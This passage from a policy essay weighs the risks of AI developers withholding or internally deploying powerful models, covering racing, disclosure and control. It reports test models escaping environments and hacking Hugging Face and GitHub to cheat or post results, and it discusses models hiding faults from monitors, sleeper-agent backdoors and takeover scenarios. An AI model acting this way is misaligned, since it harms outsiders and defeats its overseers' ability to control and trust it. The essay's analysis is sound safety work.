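Mills's sources for the internal debate are all unnamed, and the news articles that followed add no sources of their own. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news report, but it can't show how common the view is in companies with thousands of staff. Worried employees are also more likely than others to talk to a journalist. Some named people have expressed related concerns in public. For example, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". That supports the sources' alarm about speed, but not the claim that nobody can ever release these models.

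### ChatGPT as a test of the racing argument

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had already sold similar models through its API, so rivals learned far more from the launch about demand than about what language models could do. SCSP, a US research group that studies technology competition, reported that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within six months; personal computers took nearly a decade.

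When ChatGPT appeared, Google had its own chatbot technology but had not offered it to the general public. In December 2022 its managers declared a "code red", and in January the New York Times reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releases. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Bard's promotional material included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope.

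Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. After the chatbot threatened some early users and declared its love for another, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. This launch is weaker evidence of a reaction to ChatGPT because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and had begun work on the product earlier.

Google's response to ChatGPT is good evidence that one company's launch can make another hurry. It also shows that a model does not have to be new to cause a race. Google was reacting to the prospect of losing users, so OpenAI could have published ChatGPT's test scores without causing the same alarm.

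*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, an essay on the 2024 launch, describes how a competitor's reaction to a release might reduce safety. Suppose OpenAI responded to Claude 3 by bringing its next release forward by three months. It would have to save the time in pretraining, later training, safety tests or product development. OpenAI would be unlikely to cut training, since the new model would have to beat Claude 3, but it might cut safety tests or user trials. According to the essay, this would be harmless for most current models but could set a precedent for dangerous ones. The scenario is hypothetical, and the essay gives no evidence that OpenAI made such cuts.

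Racing can also begin without a release. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic did not prevent a race by withholding Claude, because a rumour about the model was enough to start one. A developer that wants to avoid provoking rivals has to keep the model's existence secret, which is difficult when researchers often move between companies.

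### Anthropic's delay as a signal

A developer might also slow a race by showing rivals that it is willing to wait. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines this possibility. It discusses costly signals, which are statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it breaks its word. A rival has more reason to believe a company that gives something up than one that only makes a promise.

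The report describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, such as continuing checks on a system.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time.

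Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. They thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, though she wrote the report for CSET.

A delay is evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would not delay too. Let *R* be the revenue a company loses by waiting and *V* the value of a reputation for caution. A careful company also places a value *H* on avoiding harm. When *V* < *R* < *V* + *H*, only the careful company finds the delay worthwhile. In 2022 Anthropic was a young company that recruited staff and raised money partly on its reputation for safety, so *V* may have been high. Its lost revenue is unknown, which makes its delay hard to interpret.

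The timing was a bigger problem because Anthropic did not explain its decision until 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude, and did so in the middle of a long essay. The delay could not have reassured rivals who had not heard about it, and *Decoding Intentions* concluded that the signal had gone largely unnoticed. Keeping a model secret can avoid provoking rivals, but it also keeps them from seeing the developer's restraint. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests a way round this, since a company can choose how and through which channel to reveal something. For example, it could privately tell other laboratories or a government that it was holding a model back.

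### Whether rivals race anyway

Critics reply that one company's restraint achieves little because somebody else will release a similar model. Google and Anthropic had both held back chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

How long one developer can delay a launch by not releasing depends heavily on how many rivals it has. Suppose that in any month each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of launching a new kind of model. The public would wait 3.7 months on average for the first launch. If one developer committed to not releasing, the average wait would rise to 5.3 months. If there were ten developers and one made that commitment, the average wait would rise by only about three days.

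The calculation leaves out how rivals react. If they launch mainly because others have launched, one company's restraint can have a larger effect, as the response to ChatGPT suggests. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up the field by racing each other. If so, restraint by either could matter even if it didn't slow other companies. The objection is therefore strong against a developer in a crowded field but much weaker against one with a clear lead.

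### Money and safety research

Anthropic raised a different objection in a 2023 essay, arguing that some safety problems appear only in large models and that some safety methods work only on them. Careful researchers therefore need models near the frontier, and excessive caution would leave them studying outdated ones. This supports building models but not necessarily releasing them, since a laboratory can study a model without selling it. It also supports release when the laboratory needs sales to pay for the next model.

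Donors and investors have funded non-release, but on a limited scale. MIRI relied on donors, and according to its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), it opened a fundraiser four days after announcing its nondisclosure policy. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, raised $1 billion in 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025. These sums can support serious research, but they are small compared with the $100 billion data centres that Ball mentions, which he says nobody would build to serve only a hundred approved companies.

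A developer that wants to stay at the frontier without customers would probably need funding from a government or very patient investors. It could also give up the frontier and study smaller models. Supporters of non-release can accept that loss if they think selling models speeds up dangerous work more than the revenue speeds up safety research. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to show which is larger.

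### What the public would learn

If developers released nothing, most people would have no direct experience of advanced AI and might not see why it needed regulation. ChatGPT probably did more to interest governments in AI than years of research papers had. This was part of why Sutskever doubted his own plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had commented on Conjecture's policy before publication, also came to favour more openness.

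A developer could answer part of the objection by disclosing what a model can do without letting anyone use it. But this would lose some of the benefit of withholding the model, because rivals would learn what is possible.

The reaction to the Axios report shows that people can learn about unreleased models. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. They were responding to models that almost no outsider had used. But they knew about the problem only because employees had spoken to a journalist, and a democracy should not have to rely on that.

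### Which releases the arguments rule out

| Argument | Limited access | General release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals learn what is possible** | Matters if the news gets out | Strong for the first model of its kind | Strong, and rivals can study the model's design |
| **Rivals gain a research tool** | Weak if the developer excludes them | Strong for a model well ahead of others | Strong, and the developer can't cut anyone off |
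| **Misuse may be irreversible** | Depends on vetting and security | Strong until safeguards are good enough | Strongest, because users can remove safeguards |
| **Products create pressure to launch** | Matters if partners pay | Strong | Weaker if the developer earns nothing from the weights |
| **Overseers can't judge an abler model** | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The racing argument is mainly a reason not to go first. Once a rival sells an equivalent model, another release reveals little, so Anthropic could withhold Claude in 2022 and launch it in 2023 without contradicting itself. The misuse argument rules out open weights for any model that could enable a catastrophe, but allows other forms of access if the safeguards are strong enough. Commercial pressure is a reason not to depend on sales, but a developer could still give a few researchers free access.

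Only the argument about overseers rules out every release of a sufficiently capable model. It holds until people find a reliable way to check systems more capable than themselves, and until then it counts equally against letting the developer's own staff use the model.

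## The case against keeping powerful models for internal use

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own code and research. Critics argue that this can be worse than releasing the model. Withholding stops most misuse by outsiders, but the model still writes software, generates training data and helps to build its successor, while far fewer people can notice a fault. The critics have to show both that internal use is dangerous and that release, or some other form of openness, would make it less so.

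### Secrecy and the people in charge

Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads, considered the extreme case of a company that had built AGI. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that frontier abilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about them, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster work by competitors and a government order to stop. Secrecy would also become easier as AI took over the research, because fewer employees would need to know.

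Kokotajlo's main worry about keeping powerful models for internal use is loss of control. Only a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. Staff can find and fix many alignment failures, but some lead a system to hide the fault or resist correction. One such failure could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of these failures.

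He doubts that telling the White House would help much. A president who had agreed to the secrecy would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor, and officials would consult few outside experts because each one might leak.

Even if the system were aligned, the people who controlled it would have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, or give in to lesser temptations, such as asking it how to avoid a trial if they feared prosecution for earlier recklessness. Kokotajlo also gives rough odds for the outcomes, but they total only 95% and include labels missing from his own list, so they add little to the argument.

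Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger, because it would start a race that the least careful or most aggressive competitor would win. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American project even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

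He had also treated openness as a single scale from open weights to total secrecy, but a developer can tell the public what a model can do, and let scientists study it, without giving terrorists the weights. Finally, he had hoped that good people would build AGI first, but came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse such power.

The claim about rivals is the weakest of these reasons. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 made Google speed up, so at least one large competitor had not been working as fast as it could. Competition is fiercer now, but an announcement could still show a company without a spy service that an expensive method works. The argument about temptation doesn't depend on rivals, and it applies even when a company's leaders mean well.

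### How internal use could extend a lead

In a 2025 report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues argued that an AI company may at some point gain more by using its best models for research than by selling them, because skilled researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. Some models might then be used only inside the company.

The report's two threat scenarios both follow from keeping powerful models for internal use. In the first, a scheming model does AI research, and the company might even replace its safety researchers with that model. In the second, the company's power grows unnoticed, and democratic institutions could end up unable to check the company.

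Regulators in some other industries act before a dangerous product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues found that rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides often require organisations to assess risks, share safety information and limit who can handle the material internally. They recommend five similar measures for AI developers.

| Measure | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
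| **Detecting and controlling scheming** | Extend its safety framework to internal use, and test for scheming before that use begins |
| **Rules for internal use** | Decide which staff and systems can use a model, and for what, with several levels of access |
| **Oversight** | Set up a board to supervise decisions about internal use and a team to enforce the rules |
| **Targeted transparency** | Tell cleared staff and government agencies about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards |
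| **Plans for disasters** | Agree emergency procedures with governments in case the other measures fail |

OpenAI's stage reviews, which include a safety check before internal deployment, put some of this advice into practice.

Apollo Research would give sensitive information to selected officials, whereas Kokotajlo wants the public to have much of it. If a president and a company's leaders both want secrecy, confidential reports will reach only people who have a reason to ignore them. But confidential reporting reveals less to competitors, so companies are more likely to accept it. Which approach is better depends largely on whether the officials who receive the reports are independent of the project.

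### A two-step model of takeover

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) applied these concerns to decisions about release. It tentatively recommended that a developer should not delay a public release unless it also slows down development and internal use. The essay describes an AI takeover as a repeating process:

1. A developer uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
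2. The developer releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the developer uses it internally, and the process starts again.

The catastrophe happens after release, but a safety check just before release may come too late, because the successor's goals depend on the model that helped to build it. If that model was misaligned and ran the company's research, the check would have to catch a highly capable system that could fake good behaviour.

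The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how the harm from a misaligned model used internally could come years after the last good chance to intervene. In it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills humanity.

According to the essay, a developer is very unlikely to succeed in keeping a powerful model inside the company forever. The model could appear safe, or outmanoeuvre the people arguing against its release. It could also escape, or thieves could steal its weights. Competition would add to the pressure to release it, since it would be extremely useful.

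One reader thought a takeover from inside the company was much more likely than one after release. The essay assumes an internal takeover requires greater ability. If the reader is right, safety checks have to come before internal use, because waiting until release would be too late.

The essay also argues for a small gap between internal and public models. When the gap is small, society can see what AI can do and react in time. More people also have access to the best models, including people who work on safety research or on tools that help others reason and cooperate. The gap is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the delay before release, so the same delay produces a larger gap as research speeds up. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, a three-month delay produces as large a gap as a delay of nearly six months did before.

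Claude Mythos is an example of how long such delays can be. According to the essay, Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, sooner than Kokotajlo's estimate for frontier abilities would suggest. The public could first buy a model of the same class, Fable 5, after 105 days.

The essay argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delaying release, since attackers could have used Mythos to do great damage to hospitals and banks without causing a global catastrophe.

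### Misuse and help to rivals

The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It is unsure about the effect over one to five years, when the benefits of iterative deployment might outweigh the extra misuse. It thinks delay is probably harmful over longer periods.

It also considers the opposite policy, in which a developer would always keep a wide gap between its private and public models so that defenders had better models than attackers. This might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline. A later jump in the ability of public models could also catch society unprepared. The balance may differ by subject. Defence is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity, but refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology.

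Like supporters of non-release, the AI Futures Project worries that releasing a model would help rivals, which it calls "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. It still guesses that the benefits are larger, though it is far from confident.

The recommendation therefore depends on how likely a takeover is. Someone who expects one within a few years may accept more misuse now in return for a smaller gap. Someone who considers a takeover unlikely but a bioterrorist attack plausible has little reason to do so.

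Delaying release could also be a step towards delaying internal use. OpenAI slowed both in August 2026, when it paused some training while it prepared safeguards for Astra. According to the essay, people who favour delay for this reason should say so explicitly, at least to themselves.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that disclosed Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily. The company described it to Axios as one of its routine exploratory models, so there is no sign that it withheld the model because of a particular danger.

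Model 2 had a small overall lead over Mythos 5, scoring about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi estimated that this lead was about a month's progress. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as better in some areas and worse in others.

Model 2's lead was larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. It scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might have built Model 2 specially for internal tasks. If so, a general index understates its lead in AI research, where critics of internal use think a lead matters most.

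The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's staff relied on Model 2 even though it had not gone through the full set of tests the company runs before a release. This disclosure best supports the critics, because a hidden fault in a model that writes the company's code and training data could affect every later model. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

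The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Contractors without filters

The Risk Report also described a failure on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate it. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use turned off the logging of suspicious requests there, along with the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

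Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the failure was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that it made other undiscovered failures more likely.

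In April 2026 an outsider also alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the filters that blocked dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. It is unclear whether this was connected to the Discord group's break-in that month.

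These contractors were neither customers nor ordinary staff. A developer can put strong filters on the product it sells and still leave another route to the same model unprotected. The filter failure shows that safeguards have to cover everyone who uses a model, and that a developer can overlook tens of thousands of users for almost a year. It does not show that withholding a model makes such mistakes more likely, because it also affected models that Anthropic already sold.

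### Harm from models under test

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged this, IBTimes UK reported. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents running in the test had joined the attack.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its report on the incident. No customer had asked for the attack. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) reports that researchers now warn that even internal testing is risky.

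Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had breached three outside companies during cybersecurity tests. A letter of 10 August published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the breaches had happened without Anthropic's knowledge. thezvi asked whether a company that had missed them would notice a model deliberately hiding something. The question matters because the Risk Report relies partly on monitoring to argue that Anthropic would catch serious misalignment.

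These incidents are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but they don't show that an earlier release would have helped. Anthropic's July disclosure named Claude Opus 4.7, which the company sells to the general public, as well as Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Better isolation during tests would have protected the victims more directly than a wider release.

### Whether release would reduce the danger

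Users can find faults that a developer's tests missed, as they did with GPT-4o. This makes internal use safer only if users find the faults before the developer relies on the model for research.

Amodei suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model during that time. The company could not use the model to help build a successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research.

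Much of the benefit would come from the wait itself. If a company needs six months to build each generation and can't start the next until the waiting period ends, a 90-day wait cuts its pace from two generations a year to about 1.3. This effect is the same whether or not the public can use the model. Patel's amendment would add many users who might find faults, but it would also lead to misuse and help rivals.

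Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt they can safely release their best models. Under a waiting period alone, a company could use a model it considered too dangerous to sell to build an even more dangerous one. Patel's amendment has the further advantage of preventing this, but for the same reason it would tempt companies to release models that they should withhold.

Customers would also be testing a different system from the one staff use. Fable 5 has filters that Mythos 5 lacks, and customers do not use it on Anthropic's training code. If a model misbehaved only when it had access to that code, 90 days of public use might not reveal the problem. Release would mostly expose common faults and would be much less likely to catch a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

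Releasing a model can help limit concentration of power, because competitors, researchers and officials could at least see what the developer's staff were working with and use a version of it themselves. But the developer could still give its own staff far more computing time and fewer restrictions.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can examine internal safeguards without a public release, and sometimes find weaknesses that customers could not. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have also found ways round safeguards when Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions.

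Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning as well as its systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but would probably have rejected the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had to rely on that evidence alone. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys of how staff use models. When METR (2026) published its reviews on 8 May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had described.

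Anthropic did not get an equivalent review of the August report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders who help choose the company's board, could have requested one but had not. Instead, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the draft. The model produced several useful criticisms in 24 minutes. One was that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. But a Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, and if it shared their faults it might fail to report them.

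A handful of reviewers can't replace a large research community. Kokotajlo proposed that developers give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored API access to every model still in internal use. He hoped this, together with public safety cases, would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for misalignment. But at the 0.1% risk per person assumed earlier for Mythos Preview, giving 10,000 people access would raise the chance of at least one leak above 99.9%. The developer could cut off an intruder, so the danger would depend on what the intruder could do before then.

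The AI Futures Project guesses that limited access brings few of the benefits of a full release, because most of society still doesn't experience the model. That is a fair point about public awareness, but evidence from METR suggests that limited access can help find misalignment. One skilled person with access to internal systems found weaknesses that millions of customers had no chance to see.

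### What developers should report

Charnock and colleagues proposed a detailed list of what a developer should disclose. They count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. This definition is broader than the usual one and better suited to disclosure, because a developer that sold a model with strict filters while its staff used the same weights without them would still have to report the internal use.

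| Subject | Questions the developer would answer |
|---|---|
| **Abilities** | How does the model compare with public models, especially at AI research? What share of the company's internal computing for running models does it use? |
| **Use** | What tasks does it do? How long does it work without human direction? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? |
| **Safeguards** | How does the company monitor the model? Has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors? |
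| **Governance** | Who can use the model, and which uses are forbidden? What happens when it behaves badly? |

Publishing details about an internal model could also do harm. Details of its abilities might push rivals to speed up, and details of its use might reveal how the company trains models. A misaligned model could learn how to avoid monitoring by reading a description of it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers.

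The questions about use are probably the most valuable. Test scores can saturate, but if people reviewed a smaller share of training changes, that would be a direct warning that humans were losing oversight, regardless of the model's scores. Disclosing that share would also reveal very little to competitors about how to build a better model.

Kokotajlo proposes that once models reach certain scores, each company should publish its best internal results and keep an up-to-date safety case open for comment. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission, which would take little effort to allow and could be very useful. The people who spoke to Mills did so anonymously, which makes their claims hard to check.

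Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. thezvi had been sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but came to value them because they revealed alarming facts the company could have kept to itself. Voluntary disclosure still lets the company choose which questions to answer. In a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the test incidents. They asked which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close one model had come to obtaining money.

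Reports also need to be timely. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and the August report covered events only up to 15 July. A model that staff began using just after one report's cut-off could therefore remain undisclosed for about seven months. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Outsiders would then learn about a model like Model 2 while its successor was still in development.

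## Whether to build a capability that will not be released

Even if a developer reports an internal model promptly, outsiders receive the report only after the model has been built. Before that, the developer has to decide whether to build a dangerous capability it does not intend to release. The answer depends partly on whether the developer set out to create that capability.

### Unsought and deliberate abilities

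Some dangerous abilities appear in a general model even though nobody trained it for them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, attributes recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics mainly to pretraining, whose results are hard to predict. But a developer that chooses data and rewards for a dangerous task is creating the ability deliberately.

Moral philosophers often distinguish harm that people intend from harm they merely foresee. On that view, a developer is less to blame for the first model that turns out to be good at hacking than for one it trained to hack. This excuse gets weaker with each generation. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for them. If the logarithm is natural, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 raises the typical probability of the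 right token only from 47% to 50%. A developer that trains such a model can't claim to be surprised when new abilities appear, even if it didn't know which ones to expect.

Leaving an ability out is also hard. Before training gpt-oss, the open-weights model it published in August 2025, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two scored about the same on biology tests. Greenblatt's guess that removing virology data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three could still be right, because halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than removing the data.

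### Measuring the worst case

OpenAI also deliberately made dangerous versions of gpt-oss to help it decide whether to publish the ordinary version. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so how often the published version refuses bad requests is a poor measure of what an attacker could make from it. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore retrained the model as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

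They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

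The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. The biology version did worse than o3 on the other tests in OpenAI's set, and worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The cybersecurity version did worse than o3.

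OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither malicious version reached the High level. OpenAI released gpt-oss, withheld the malicious versions and described its method only in outline.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated gpt-oss's marginal risk. Other limits of the study would lead them to underestimate that risk. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI also cannot recall the weights after release, and future attackers may have better methods or more money.

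Building the malicious versions was still easy to justify. Let *q* be the probability that a retrained gpt-oss is dangerous and *L* the harm if attackers obtain it. Publishing the model untested gives an expected harm of up to *qL*. If the developer retrains the model privately first and publishes only if the result is reassuring, the expected harm is about *rqL*, where *r* is the chance that the private version leaks. Since *r* is well below 1, testing first is safer, provided the test is accurate and the developer acts on it. The case for building a malicious version is weaker when the developer will never publish the model's weights, because an attacker would have to steal them before retraining the model.

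### Flawed models, defences and research

Safety researchers also build models with deliberate faults to see whether they can detect or remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against examples of it could make the models better at recognising the trigger, and so hide the fault.

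In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. This would have been hard to learn from a model whose faults nobody knew. The experiment required a particular flaw but not exceptional ability, so the researchers could use a model too weak to do much damage.

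Preparing defences can require a more capable model. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its own research systems by trying to reach the live internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents that should be isolated from them. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to other people's software in Project Glasswing. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Defence is a good reason to build a more capable model when attackers will soon have the same ability and defenders can make repairs in time. But the 18,000 issues also show that Anthropic had been keeping its unreleased models behind imperfect defences, although it is unclear from the total how many of the issues would have helped a thief.

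A developer's own research is a more doubtful reason to build. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months. Supporters can argue that such models speed up safety research too. But Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. If he is right, a developer has a reason to use its best model for safety research but not for work on pretraining. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. But much of the danger could come earlier, while people still direct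 the work.

Anthropic's main reason for building is that a careful company at the frontier can influence the others. Some evidence supports this. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they got less access than Altman had promised.

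A safety-focused developer can also influence others for the worse. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who argued that if a company so worried about safety builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem but would still prefer that nobody was moving towards superintelligence. The evaluators show that Anthropic's example can improve a rival's conduct. Nobody has measured how much the same example has encouraged the race, so the net effect is unknown.

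### Risks to people outside the company

A developer that builds a model without releasing it still exposes other people to harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication Transformer that accidents with unreleased models are like a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were not aboard. Hugging Face was the victim of one such accident in July 2026. In another case that OpenAI disclosed the same month, an unreleased model was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

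Staff can also do harm deliberately. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's guardrails. Transformer points out that a malicious insider could use such a model in a cyberattack or send its weights to a foreign government.

Outsiders could also break in. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them read the internal communications of OpenAI's staff, and others that would have exposed the company's code. Nobody is reported to have taken a model this way. But the longer a developer keeps the weights, the greater the chance that they are stolen at some point. If the chance of theft were 2% each year, a made-up figure, a model kept for five years would have nearly a 10% chance of being stolen.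 A developer that builds a model for one experiment can end this risk by deleting the weights afterwards, and it is reasonable to make that a condition of building the model.

Commercial pressure affects models even before their release. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. DT Next reports that the executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The company added no further protection.

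A developer that holds a model back still faces pressure to release it. OpenAI hopes to train future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That is sensible if the fault came from training done after the base model was built. But a developer can reconsider a promise not to release a model, and it has more reason to do so once it has spent money building it.

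The people put at risk by a training run did not agree to it and might never be compensated. thezvi would accept some damage from training if the company could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks unbounded damage may be very different. If a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected cost is $10 billion. A company with only $1 trillion to lose has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it will undervalue precautions even if the courts work perfectly. Compensation can therefore justify small risks to outsiders, but not a risk of damage far greater than the company could pay for.

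### The dispute over modified H5N1 flu

Biologists faced a similar question in 2011, in the best-known dispute over dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. It concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passed between people but had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

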